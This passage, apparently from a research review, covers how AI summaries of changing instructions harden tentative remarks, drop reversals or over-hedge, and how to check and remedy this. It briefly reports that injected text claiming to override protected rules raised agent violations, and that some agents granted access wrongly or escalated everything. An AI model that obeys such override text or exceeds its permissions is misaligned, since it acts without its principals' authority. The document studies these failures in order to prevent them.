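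On average, models identified an obligation in everyday sentences with "should" (79%) almost as often as in those with "must" (86%). If models treat the two words as nearly equivalent, a digest could easily turn a recommendation into a requirement.

People and GPT-4o also differed on duties stated without an obligation word such as "must". For one set of these sentences, people gave an average rating of 3.11 and GPT-4o gave 0.30. Laws often state duties this way. French statutes, for example, typically use the plain present tense, as in "the employer pays". A model that relies on words like "must" might report such a duty as a description of what employers usually do. Park and colleagues tested judgments about sentences, so they did not measure how often either error happens in summaries.

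*The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) compares how often people and models use obligation words in stories, answers to questions, student essays and personal advice. Models used "should", "have to" and "had to" less often than people did, but in answers and instructions they used "need to" at least as often. The results for "must" are less clear, because the abstract lists it among the underused words and the introduction lists it among those that models use at least as often as people.

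The texts did not include summaries. A model summarizing a law can copy the original verb, whereas a model giving advice has to choose its own. A lower overall count also doesn't mean that any particular duty has become weaker. The finding is a reason to check digests for substitutions, such as "need to" where a policy has "should", but it is not evidence that models make them.

The most detailed look at exceptions comes from another task, translating rules into formal logic. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, used a logic that marks each conclusion as an obligation [O], a permission [P] or a prohibition [F], and lets one rule override another. In that notation, section 8 from July 2027 would look roughly like this:

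r₁: unused(x), returnedWithin14Days(x) ⇒ [O] refund(x)

r₂: madeToOrder(x) ⇒ [P] ¬refund(x)

r₂ > r₁

The symbol ¬ means "not", and the last line means that r₂ prevails when both rules apply. A shop may therefore refuse to refund goods made to order, but nothing forbids it from refunding them.

The researchers asked models to translate part of Australia's consumer code for telephone companies. One provision forbids a company to close a complaint except in four cases, such as when the customer consents. One output turned the permission to close a complaint with consent into a duty to close it. Another listed all four permissions but left out the general prohibition, which is close to the "Gift cards are refundable" error in the refund summary.

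An early version of the prompt produced the change from permission to obligation, but later versions did not. Horner and colleagues do, however, describe a common problem with conditions, where models included too many, too few or the wrong ones. The tests covered only a few provisions and no summaries, but they suggest that even when a digest has the right verb, it still needs checking to see whether it correctly states when the rule does not apply.

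## How to check whether stance and current status survived

Researchers designed most faithfulness checks to catch wrong names, dates and events. A check on changing instructions also has to catch summaries that present a tentative remark as firm or a cancelled rule as current. The bad summary of the support manager's messages is a useful test: "The refund limit is $200. Gift cards are refundable. Copy finance on large refunds. Receipts are required above $50."

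| Check | What it takes in | What it returns | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | A source passage and a summary sentence | The probability that the passage supports the sentence | Later messages that cancel the passage |
| Question answering | The source and questions written from the summary | How well the answers match | Anything the summary leaves out |
| Certainty classifier | One text | A certainty score | Changes in wording that already scores high |
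| Pairwise judge | A statement and its rewrite | Which is more certain, and how clearly | Cancelled rules that were firm to begin with |
| Checklist | The source, the summary and a list of questions | A score for each question | Errors that no question covers |
| Behavioural test | The summary and some test cases | What a reader believes or an agent does | Errors that no test case touches |

### Entailment models and question answering

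An entailment model accepts the receipts sentence because message 8 supports it. Question answering can fail in the same way. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes how one model writes questions from the summary, another answers them from the source, and software compares the answers. From the receipts sentence, the first model might write, "Above what amount are receipts required?" The second would find $50 in message 8, and the answers would match.

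The question "Does a customer need a receipt today?" would expose the error, provided the answering model's input included message 9 and the fact that the audit was still running. But questions written from the summary would not cover the $100 threshold, because the summary omits it. An evaluator can partly fix this by also writing a question for each rule in the source.

General measures of similarity are no substitute for checking stance and status directly. Du and colleagues calculated BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts, for their clinical summaries. The score stayed around 82% in every condition, even though the summaries had stated many hedged diagnoses as certain.

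*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad, 2024) found that all the metrics tested did much worse on examples that required reasoning beyond surface features. Adding harmless sentences with no content raised the scores of most metrics. Asking ChatGPT for a direct assessment was the most reliable method, but a language model may judge a claim from its own knowledge instead of the source, especially when the claim is about a well-known law.

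### Certainty scores for single texts

The simplest way to measure certainty is to count how often words and phrases from a list of hedges appear, but the list has to suit the text. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), which studied Japanese YouTube videos, counted formal and conversational hedges separately and found that compression mainly removed the conversational ones. A list drawn from scientific papers could miss "let me think". *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes that hedge words are precise signs of uncertainty but that detecting them depends heavily on the subject area.

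Counting words also marks a hedge as lost when the model has only reworded it. In a pilot by Kwon, a model changed "(unconfirmed)" to "pending confirmation", and the scorer recorded a lost hedge. Kwon reports that automatic detection finds only about half of lost hedges and attributions, because people can express doubt in unlimited ways.

Trained classifiers use the whole sentence. Belem and colleagues tested several based on SciBERT, a small model trained on scientific text. They had two language models edit each of 400 scientific findings to sound slightly more or less certain. The classifiers scored each version separately, and the researchers compared the scores.

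On a scale from −2 to 2, one classifier gave the weakened versions a median change of −1.03 but the strengthened versions a median change of only 0.04. Many of the originals had already scored near the maximum. Another classifier put the probability that "These findings suggested the importance of liver pathogenesis" was certain at 0.997, so the version with "strongly support" could score only slightly higher, at 0.999. The 0.997 is more worrying, because it means the classifier rated "suggested" as almost completely certain.

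Using a newer model was not enough to solve the problem. When GPT-5.4 nano scored each text separately from 0 to 1, the median difference was again about zero. Belem and colleagues attribute this to the model having no second text for comparison, so it often gave the same score to sentences that differed by a word such as "potentially".

The clinical benchmark also suggests that comparison helps. Gemini 2.5 Flash was good at recognizing findings that a report ruled out (an F1 score of 94.6 out of 100) but much worse at recognizing "possible" ones (67.0). When it labelled several findings together, its score for "possible" findings rose to 76.2.

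### The pairwise certainty judge

Belem and colleagues measured distortion with a judge, GPT-5.4 mini, that compares the source and the rewrite directly. They labeled the two only as "Text A" and "Text B". The judge describes the signs of certainty in each, then picks a point on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B".

The judge compares each pair in both orders, because models can favour a text because it comes first or second. If both verdicts favour the same text but differ in strength, the weaker verdict applies. If they favour different texts, the pair counts as unchanged.

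Suppose the judge compares the source, "I'm leaning towards $200, let me think", with the summary, "The refund limit is $200", in both orders. It rates the summary clearly more certain in one order and slightly more certain in the other. The final rating is "slightly more certain", or +1 on a scale from −2 to 2.

The judge gave contradictory verdicts on 7% to 13% of science paraphrases and 10% to 18% of news versions, depending on which model wrote the text. The researchers had a stronger model, GPT-5.1, review these cases. It rated half of them as ties, found a decrease in certainty in 11.3% and an increase in 4.2%, and gave contradictory verdicts on 33.9%. Counting them all as unchanged is therefore reasonable, though it misses some real shifts.

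#### How well it matches human judgment

For the human comparison, 129 US adults with university degrees rated pairs from a set of 240 on the same five-point scale. Each person judged 20 pairs without knowing which text a model had written. They often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The researchers compared each person's answers with the average of the other people's using Kendall's tau, which measures from −1 to 1 how similarly two sets of answers rank the pairs. The average person scored 0.34 and the judge scored 0.47. The judge also scored 0.16 higher than the strongest older classifier (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.25).

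When people disagree this much, outscoring one typical person is a modest standard. The judge is more reliable on large shifts. In an earlier test with three possible answers, it detected 99 of 100 deliberately weakened sentences and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. But it reported a shift in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, including nine shifts towards greater certainty. Some of the small shifts behind the distortion rates for rewriting may therefore be false alarms.

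Belem and colleagues validated the judge only for pairs that express the same claim, and say that other uses need separate validation. In their prompt, the judge has to choose which text presents its "main finding" more confidently, but a manager's statement that they are leaning towards $200 is not a finding. An evaluator would also have to match each summary sentence to a message first, and would miss the suspension if they matched the receipts sentence to message 8.

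### Checklists

A checklist replaces one broad question about faithfulness with many narrow ones. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a model write 30 questions for judging summaries. One group of six is specifically about certainty. In paraphrase, these six ask:

1. Does the summary state an uncertain, tentative or conditional claim as definite?
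2. Does it add confidence or precision that the source lacks, with words such as "proves" or "exactly"?
3. Does it give probabilities and frequencies the same strength as the source does?
4. Does it overstate a conclusion by leaving out hedges?
5. Does it keep each claim tied to the person or study it came from, without implying a wider consensus?
6. Does it turn a hypothesis or an early idea into an established fact?

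The $200 sentence would do badly on questions 1, 4 and 6. Several questions in the other groups also ask whether the summary presents something uncertain as definite, so anyone using the full checklist would count this one error many times. Of the six certainty questions, only question 3 clearly covers claims that the summary has made too weak.

None of the 30 questions is about whether a later statement cancelled an earlier one. One question outside the certainty group covers missing conditions, limitations or exceptions that change the meaning, and a careful judge might use it to catch the missing suspension. For instructions, it would be safer to add a direct question: "Does the summary present as current anything that a later message withdrew, suspended or replaced?" A second could ask whether the summary makes any firm rule sound optional or uncertain.

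In the full method, a model scores each question from 1 to 10, and software averages the scores within five groups. A small neural network trained on English examples then uses the averages to classify the summary as faithful or unfaithful. On news summaries in eight other languages, the method reached a balanced accuracy of 74.9% with Qwen3-235B, compared with 70.1% when the model judged faithfulness directly and 72.0% with the best competing checklist. With gpt-oss-120b, the gain over direct judgment was only about 0.3 percentage points.

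Sheth and colleagues do not report how accurate the certainty questions are on their own. The separate answers are probably more useful than the final verdict for someone checking instructions, because averaging can hide one serious error among several good scores.

### Behavioural tests

Another approach is to test what a reader concludes from the summary. In an experiment on compressed notes, Kwon used a second model as a blind reader. It saw only the stored notes and a claim to look up, and had to say whether the notes presented the claim as established fact, presented it with a qualification, or did not contain it. The three answers distinguish hardening from omission, and the reader can recognize a hedge however it is worded.

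Even this test had a serious bug. When a note contained two signs of uncertainty, the reader often listed both in a malformed reply. The scoring software could not parse these replies, so it recorded the hedge as lost. The bug affected 6% of the trials at that point and raised the apparent advantage of one note format over another from 4.0 to 9.3 percentage points. Kwon now saves every raw reply so such failures are visible.

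The most direct way to test a summary of instructions is to give it to an agent with some realistic requests. For example, a second summary might read only, "Refunds up to $100 need no approval." The next table shows what an agent would do at the end of the month if it took each text literally.

| Request | With the correct record | With the bad summary | With the one-rule summary |
|---|---|---|---|
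| $80 refund, no receipt | Pay | Ask for a receipt | Pay |
| $150 refund, with a receipt | Ask for approval | Pay | Ask for approval |
| $40 refund on a gift card | Refuse | Pay | Pay |

The one-rule summary contains no false statement, yet it leads the assistant to refund a gift card. If the evaluator had tried only the first two requests, that summary would have looked perfect. Test cases should therefore cover every rule in the record, including the suspended ones.

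An agent can also act correctly by luck, so it helps to run the same cases without a summary. Effective retention similarly compares an agent's choices with those it makes when it hasn't been given the constraint.

### Why a check needs the whole record

Some errors can't be found by checking a single passage. For *FABLES*, an early study of book summaries, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people to check 3,158 claims from model-written summaries of 26 recently published novels they had already read. The researchers analysed 205 of the unfaithful claims. Half took indirect reasoning to refute, and the book directly contradicted 37%. One reader remarked that the right citation for a claim about a book's style would be the whole book.

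Kim and colleagues then tested automatic checkers on 723 claims from seven books, 69 of which were unfaithful claims. The table shows each method's F1 score, out of 100, for finding the unfaithful claims.

| Checker | Text it could read | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 16.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five best-matching passages | 24.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations chosen by human readers | 25.9 |
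| GPT-4 Turbo | Whole book | 38.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Whole book | 58.2 |

These models are long out of date, and current ones probably score much higher, but the comparison between rows is still informative. Quotations chosen by people who knew the book helped hardly more than a keyword search did. Better searching alone would not have fixed the problem, because the checker needed the surrounding text.

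In the refund example, a search for "Receipts are required above $50" would rank message 8 first, because the two share almost every word. Message 9 shares only the word "receipts", and a withdrawal such as "Forget that for now" would share no words with it. Searching for single passages also loses the order of the messages.

A checker therefore needs all the messages in order, with their dates, and the date for which the summary should be correct. It also needs some facts that the messages may not contain, such as whether the audit has ended.

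The most practical method is to work through the messages once, write a correct record of the rules, and compare each summary with it. Gharsallah and colleagues cite a test in which model judges missed, on average, more than half of the deliberately inserted errors, but did better with a reference answer. A person should check the rule record, because a mistake in it would affect every comparison.

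Their own experiment suggests a way to test the checker. They took correct answers and made them increasingly wrong in four steps. In one answer, they changed the date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, and by the last step they had the United States breaking away from Spanish rule. A good checker should lower its score at every step. Scores from a method that compared separate claims with the correct answer followed the growing errors more closely than scores from models that gave an overall judgment.

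Gharsallah and colleagues changed facts, but their method is easy to adapt to instructions. An evaluator could take the correct refund record, remove "until the audit ends", then restore the $200 idea, and check whether the score falls after each change.

### Scoring the refund example

An error rate means little without its denominator. For summaries of instructions, three rates cover the main risks:

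Hardening rate = tentative remarks that the summary presents as settled ÷ tentative remarks in the source

Dropped-reversal rate = reversals that the summary drops ÷ reversals in effect on the summary's date

Retention = live items that the summary mentions ÷ live items in the correct record

The manager made two tentative remarks, in messages 2 and 6. Two reversals, in messages 5 and 9, are in effect at the end of the month. Message 4 is not counted because it suspended the gift-card ban only for the outage week. The live items are the four rows of the correct record, including the suspended receipts rule.

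The evaluation should also measure excessive hedging. Suppose a third summary reads, "Refunds up to $100 possibly don't need approval. Gift cards may be best avoided. Perhaps copy finance on anything big. Receipts might not be needed until the audit ends." This summary doesn't present anything tentative as firm, but an assistant that took its hedges seriously would have to check with the manager before almost every refund. The over-hedging rate is the number of firm rules that a summary presents as tentative, divided by the number of firm rules in the record. This record has three firm rules: the $100 threshold, the gift-card ban and the suspension of receipts.

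| Measure | Bad summary | One-rule summary | Over-hedged summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Dropped reversals | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Over-hedging | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Retention | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Live items stated correctly | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Distortion and retention have to appear together, because the bad summary and the correct record would score the same on retention alone. The one-rule summary would get a perfect score on the first two rates alone, as would a blank page.

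The last row is the strictest and also catches an error that the first three miss. "Gift cards are refundable" comes from an expired exception, so under these definitions it is neither a hardened tentative remark nor a dropped reversal. Evaluators who expect many temporary rules should add separate counts for expired exceptions and for reported opinions such as Sara's.

Whether a hedge is an error depends on the source. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out that an added qualification can correct an overclaim, preserve a real limitation, or introduce a doubt that the source does not raise. "Perhaps copy finance" is faithful because the manager wrote "Probably best to", but "Gift cards may be best avoided" weakens the manager's "Never".

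#### How the denominator can reverse a result

Some studies divide by the number of items that survive in the summary instead of the number in the source. Du and colleagues do this for hardening, and the choice can change which summary looks worse. By this measure, Claude Haiku 4.5's patient versions were slightly worse than its handoff summaries, since it turned 45.0% of the surviving findings into flat assertions in the former and 41.9% in the latter.

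But only 32.8% of the findings survived in the patient versions, compared with 55.3% in the handoff summaries. As a share of all the findings in the source, flat assertions made up

0.328 × 0.450 ≈ 14.8% for patient versions, and

0.553 × 0.419 ≈ 23.1% for handoff summaries.

Now the patient versions look better, but only because they left out more. Readers can use the first figure to judge how far to trust what a summary contains, and an organization can use the second to see how many of its source statements end up distorted. Either figure is legitimate if the report states the denominator and gives retention next to it.

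### How much a small sample can show

The bad summary dropped both reversals, but two cases are far too few to estimate how often a model makes that error. Suppose an evaluator checks 20 reversals and finds that a model dropped 3, or 15%. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the model drops 3 of 20 reversals (p = 0.15), the interval runs from about 5% to 36%. If it drops 30 of 200, the observed rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 11% to 21%. Even if the model dropped none of the 20, the interval would reach 16%.

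The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but in tests of summaries they often aren't. Ten runs on the same nine messages produce 20 chances to drop a reversal, but they test only two reversals. Kwon made 360 comparisons per model from 60 claims and therefore calculated the uncertainty from the claims, not the comparisons.

An evaluator with a limited budget will learn more from testing new instructions from different managers than from running the same messages again. An earlier version of Kwon's experiment used ten claims, all about office work, and found a difference of 3.7 percentage points between two note formats on each of two models, which could have been due to chance. With 60 claims of seven kinds, the differences on the same two models were 15.8 and 15.3 points.

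## Ways to keep hedges, reversals and constraints in the record

The easiest remedy is to prompt the summarizer to avoid these errors. This needs no new software, but the results are mixed. Other remedies change what the system stores or what an agent reads before it acts, and they take more work to build and run.

### Telling the summarizer what to preserve

Du and colleagues tested a guarded prompt on their clinical documents, instructing the model to use only information from the source, add no diagnoses or interpretations, and keep uncertain statements uncertain. The table shows what happened to the findings that remained in the output, as percentages for the basic prompt and then the guarded prompt.

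| Model and type of text | Kept the original level of certainty | Became flat assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, handoff summary | 43 → 63 | 42 → 25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 34 → 43 | 45 → 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, handoff summary | 46 → 63 | 38 → 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 39 → 46 | 43 → 37 |
| gpt-oss-120b, handoff summary | 44 → 56 | 38 → 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 38 → 48 | 43 → 34 |

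The prompt helped every model on both tasks, and fewer than 2% of the surviving findings became more tentative than the source. But even in the best results, more than a third of the findings did not keep their original level of certainty.

The models also kept more findings under the guarded prompt. As a share of all findings in the source, Claude Haiku 4.5's flat assertions fell from 23% to 17% in handoff summaries but stayed at about 15% in patient versions. Patients would have read more findings with the correct hedges, but about as many flat assertions as before.

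The study's prompt gave several instructions at once, so the results can't show how much the one about uncertainty contributed. Belem and colleagues added their instructions one at a time, first to preserve the meaning, then to add nothing unsupported, and finally not to shift the certainty. Together, the three instructions reduced distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% in science paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news versions, averaged over five models.

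The first two instructions reduced hardening and softening in proportion, so hardening remained more common. Only the third roughly balanced the two. With it, 19.4% of sentences in paraphrases still became firmer, down from 26.7%, and about as many became more tentative. This balance does little to help someone following instructions, because softening one rule does not correct a suggestion that was turned into a rule elsewhere.

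A vaguer request for accuracy can make summaries less faithful. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models, "do not introduce any inaccuracies", the odds of a broad claim nearly doubled compared with a plain request for a summary (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The share of medical summaries that introduced a broader claim rose from 29% to 67% for DeepSeek and from 48% to 61% for ChatGPT-4o, but fell from 14% to 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

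Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant when told not to, but they have not tested that explanation. A simpler possibility is that the prompt didn't define inaccuracy, and a model may treat "the treatment is effective" as accurate. For a manager's messages, it therefore seems safer to list the errors to avoid in the prompt, namely dropping words such as "probably", omitting whose opinion each statement is, and leaving out any withdrawal, suspension or end date. Nobody appears to have tested such a prompt on changing instructions.

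Belem and colleagues suggest stronger measures that they did not test, such as showing the model good examples, training it to preserve the source's level of certainty, or having a second model reject drafts that change the source's stance. The rejection step could use their pairwise judge, which would add two model calls for every sentence it checks.

### Should the temperature be lower?

Developers can also change a model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely next word, which is called greedy decoding.

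Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0 for important summaries, because the odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at that setting than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues, however, found that greedy decoding increased distortion of certainty by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, compared with their usual temperature of 1. Most of the increase was hardening.

Both results may be right, because the studies measured different things. A summary can limit a claim to the patients in a trial and still drop the word "may". The studies also differed in their models, the length of their texts and the temperature they compared with 0. A temperature of 0 could plausibly make summaries lose more hedges if the firm verb is usually the most likely one, since with some randomness the model would sometimes choose the hedged wording.

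Du and colleagues ran all their tests at temperature 0 and still saw severe hardening, so a low temperature does not prevent it. In summaries of instructions, hardening matters more than broad claims, because correct rules are usually broad anyway. These results are a reason not to assume that temperature 0 is safer, but they are too little evidence to recommend a higher setting.

### Keeping doubt in stored notes

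Agent memory often loses hedges and other qualifiers when a model turns a conversation into notes. Kwon changed the instructions for that step, telling the model to keep any hedge, source or indication of timing instead of recording a remark as settled fact.

In a test with five second-hand remarks about Alice's promotion, the new instructions cut wrong grants of access from 45% to 10%. The agent also escalated 70% of requests, up from 35%, so someone had to handle more questions. The notes still recorded the claim in all five cases. When the original statement was firm and authoritative, the note stayed firm, and the agent neither made a wrong decision nor escalated needlessly. These results are encouraging, but the test was very small and the model still dropped some hedges.

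The position of the doubt in the note matters. Kwon also tried leaving the claim firm and attaching a label saying nobody had verified it. The next table shows the results for the access agent, in percent.

| Record and outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False record, no label: wrong grants | 77 | 77 | 77 | 77 | 77 |
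| False record, "unverified" label: wrong grants | 18 | 33 | 77 | 77 | 71 |
| Correct record, "unverified" label: needless escalations | 42 | 74 | 14 | 0 | 19 |
| Correct record, "do not trust" instruction: needless escalations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The label had little or no effect on three of the models. The two Claude models responded to it, but they also escalated many requests that a correct record should have settled. A stronger instruction not to trust the record stopped every wrong grant by making the agents escalate everything, which makes the record useless.

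These results are hard to reconcile with Kwon's other test, in which the wording "recorded but never verified" prevented almost all wrong grants. Kwon attributes the difference to agents ignoring a label beside a firm claim but noticing doubt within the claim itself. That is plausible, but the two tests also used different requests and exact wording.

Labels can work in other settings. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes a study in which memory systems kept claims but dropped their sources' limits on using them. Storing each memory with a label showing its authority eliminated the unauthorized actions that had followed. Kwon's test of compressed notes also found that a labelled field preserved uncertainty better than a bracketed hedge did. A cautious design would therefore use both a status field reading "proposal" and a sentence reading "The manager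 is leaning towards $200 but has not decided."

The most effective remedy in Kwon's study was giving the models a second source. Three models received a false record saying that Alice was an admin, along with a directory that correctly listed her as a viewer. They never wrongly granted a request or escalated one needlessly, and they still granted legitimate ones. Even when the record was worded as plain fact, the models followed the directory.

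Kwon designed the directory to be correct, so the result doesn't cover sources that are out of date. For refunds, the second source could be a policy page that the manager maintains. A page that an assistant generated from the same faulty notes would repeat the error.

### A separate list of constraints

Constraints can also bypass the summarizer entirely. Wang and colleagues built an extractor that keeps them in a list of their own. It uses a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, without extra training, and works as follows:

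1. After each user message, the extractor reads that message, the assistant's previous reply and the current list. It uses the reply only to understand phrases such as "do that going forward", and the list only to avoid duplicates.
2. It asks whether each instruction would still apply if the user raised an unrelated question several turns later. If this is unclear, it leaves the instruction out.
3. For each constraint it finds, it writes one standard sentence and copies a short piece of the user's wording as evidence.
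4. It adds new constraints to the list.
5. When compaction occurs, the software attaches the list to the end of the summary.

The list retained 90.3% of constraints in the long chats, 93.7% in tool use and 95.1% in research. Compliance on the multiple-choice test rose from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%, close to the level reached when the user had just repeated the constraint. The extractor took at most about 13 seconds to process a history of 100,000 tokens, even with hundreds of user messages.

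A better summarizing prompt helped much less than the extractor. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt asking the model to state every lasting constraint explicitly, with its conditions and details. In the chat histories, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The extractor probably does better because it reads one message at a time, while the summarizer has to find the constraint among hundreds.

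The extractor would probably do worse on ordinary instructions than these results suggest, because the constraints in the main tests began with "For the rest of this session", which nearly answers the question in step 2. Limits on actions, such as waiting for approval, are often the most important constraints, but they had the lowest retention of any type, at 88.2%. Retention also doesn't measure how often the extractor mistook a one-off request for a lasting rule.

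*Governance Decay* (2026) similarly inserts an organization's safety rules word for word after every compaction. Violations fell to 0% across seven models. The rules took up only about 47 tokens, and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions.

Another option is to shorten only bulky material, such as old tool results. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which agents fixed as many software bugs with placeholders for old tool results as with summaries, at lower cost. But shortening can also lose constraints. In tests by Wang and colleagues, keeping only the last five turns lost almost every constraint, even though nothing was rewritten. The review's conclusion that constraints are lost through rewriting and not through shortening is therefore too strong. Placeholders will probably protect instructions only if the user's messages are kept in full.

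### What a withdrawal requires

Wang and colleagues' extractor can add entries to its list but cannot remove or change them. Suppose the support manager writes "Require receipts above $50" and later "Scrap the receipts rule". The extractor would list the first message but might well skip the second, because its prompt excludes one-off corrections and the message imposes no new constraint. If it did, the software would restore the cancelled rule after every compaction.

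If the extractor did add the withdrawal, the list would contain both statements and the agent would have to work out which applied. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a test in which memory that could only grow did worse than no memory once facts had reversed. Revoking the contradicted entries kept accuracy up.

A system has to find an entry before it can revoke it. *TRACE* (2026) describes a way to keep shared agent memory valid. Its method applies explicit withdrawals, such as "Scrap the $200 idea", directly. For implicit changes, a scanner proposes pairs of statements that might conflict, and a verifier checks each pair against the original wording and its order in time. Two statements don't conflict just because they share a topic, so a later chat about train travel does not cancel an itinerary. A confirmed change of destination, however, can cancel a recommendation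 based on the old destination. "Gift cards are fine for this week's outage" needs the verifier's check because it doesn't explicitly withdraw anything.

The system also has to check who is withdrawing the rule. In *Governance Decay*, text claiming to override the protected rules raised violations from 0% to 17% under the simplest version of the remedy. If a customer sends an email saying that the receipts rule no longer applies, the system should keep the rule in force.

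*ResidualAuth* (2026) tests agents on permissions that people pass on to each other, where revoking one permission may also end others that depended on it. If the manager let Sara approve exceptions and then took that power back, the assistant would need to know whether the exceptions she had already approved still stood.

The old entry should stay in the record with a new status, since a suspended rule may return, and the agent has to see that status. One memory product tested in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* returned revoked policies by default without showing the agent that they were revoked. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that a withdrawn item can remain in copies, summaries, saved plans and rules derived from it, and recommends checking each separately.

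### Restating what applies now

An agent can have the right instruction in its context and still act on an old one. Tack and colleagues tested two reminders with GPT-5.5 on database queries. In one, they told the model at every turn after the first to list all the conditions from the conversation that applied to the question before answering it. In the other, they gave the model a correct list of those conditions, with the latest value of anything the user had revised.

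Both helped, and the correct list helped more, but with either one the model still scored lower than when it received the whole task in one message.

The simulator had the right conditions because it had written the conversation. A real system would have to take them from its own record, and any mistake in that record would be repeated at every turn. Asking the model to list the conditions avoids relying on the record, but the model must then track the changes itself. Its list is still useful if the manager can see it, because the manager could catch an error such as "Receipts required above $50" before it affected a customer.

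Reminders also use tokens at every turn, and agents can ignore them, as the agent sometimes did in the inbox experiment. The software should block any hard-to-undo action until the principal approves it, whatever instructions the agent is working from.

### A rule record for the refund messages

These findings suggest a design that keeps every message word for word, gives each a status, and links each reversal to the statement it changes. The design combines remedies that researchers have mostly studied separately, and no trial has tested it as a whole. The table applies it to the support manager's messages as of 30 June, using invented dates.

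| No. | Date | Exact words | Kind of statement | Status on 30 June | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 June | Refunds up to $100 need no approval. | Rule: no obligation to ask | In force | None |
| 2 | 3 June | I'm leaning towards $200, let me think. | Proposal | Dropped; never in force | Would have changed 1 |
| 3 | 5 June | Never refund gift cards. | Rule: prohibition | In force | None |
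| 4 | 9 June | Gift cards are fine for this week's outage. | Temporary permission | Expired 14 June | Exception to 3 |
| 5 | 11 June | Scrap the $200 idea. | Withdrawal | Complete | Closes 2; leaves 1 unchanged |
| 6 | 15 June | Probably best to copy finance on anything big. | Advice | Stands; "big" undefined | None |
| 7 | 17 June | Sara thinks we should require receipts. | Sara's opinion, reported by the manager | Never a rule | Same subject as 8 |
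| 8 | 18 June | Require receipts above $50. | Rule: obligation | Suspended | None |
| 9 | 24 June | Forget receipts until the audit is over. | Suspension | In effect until the audit ends | Suspends 8 |

Software would use the table to produce a short list of the rules that apply that day. The assistant would read that list before each refund and would not normally need to read the whole table. On 10 June, the list would allow refunds on gift cards for customers affected by the outage. On 30 June, it would include the rule "Do not refund gift cards."

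The links matter most when a temporary rule ends. When the manager reports that the audit is over, the software closes entry 9, follows its link and restores entry 8. This brings back the original sentence, including the $50 condition. If a summary had wrongly reduced the rule to "Receipts are required", the software could rebuild the summary from the table.

A model would still have to classify each message and propose its link, and it could get either wrong. The best time to do both is when the message arrives, before the model has a long series of changes to reconstruct.

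#### Asking the principal to confirm

Only the manager can settle some of these questions. A good request for confirmation includes the original words and the proposed effect, so the manager can answer without searching through old messages. For example, a request might read, "On 24 June you wrote, 'Forget receipts until the audit is over.' Does this suspend the rule requiring receipts above $50, or did you mean something else?"

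Asking the manager to confirm all nine messages would be tiresome, and the manager may start approving them without reading. Six need no question, because messages 1, 3 and 8 state clear rules, message 5 specifies what it withdraws, and messages 2 and 7 change nothing. That leaves three questions for the month: whether the outage exception covers customers who ask late, how large a "big" refund is, and who will tell the assistant when the audit ends.

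The assistant also needs a default while it waits for an answer. If a message might forbid something, the assistant should stop doing it at once and then ask, since an unnecessary pause is usually easier to repair than an unauthorized refund. If a message might permit something new but its scope is unclear, the assistant should keep applying the old rule to the doubtful cases. A customer affected by the outage who asks about a gift card on 16 June would then have to wait for the manager's reply. An organization that finds such delays unacceptable could let the assistant decide small cases and send the manager a weekly list of them, though some of those refunds will be wrong.
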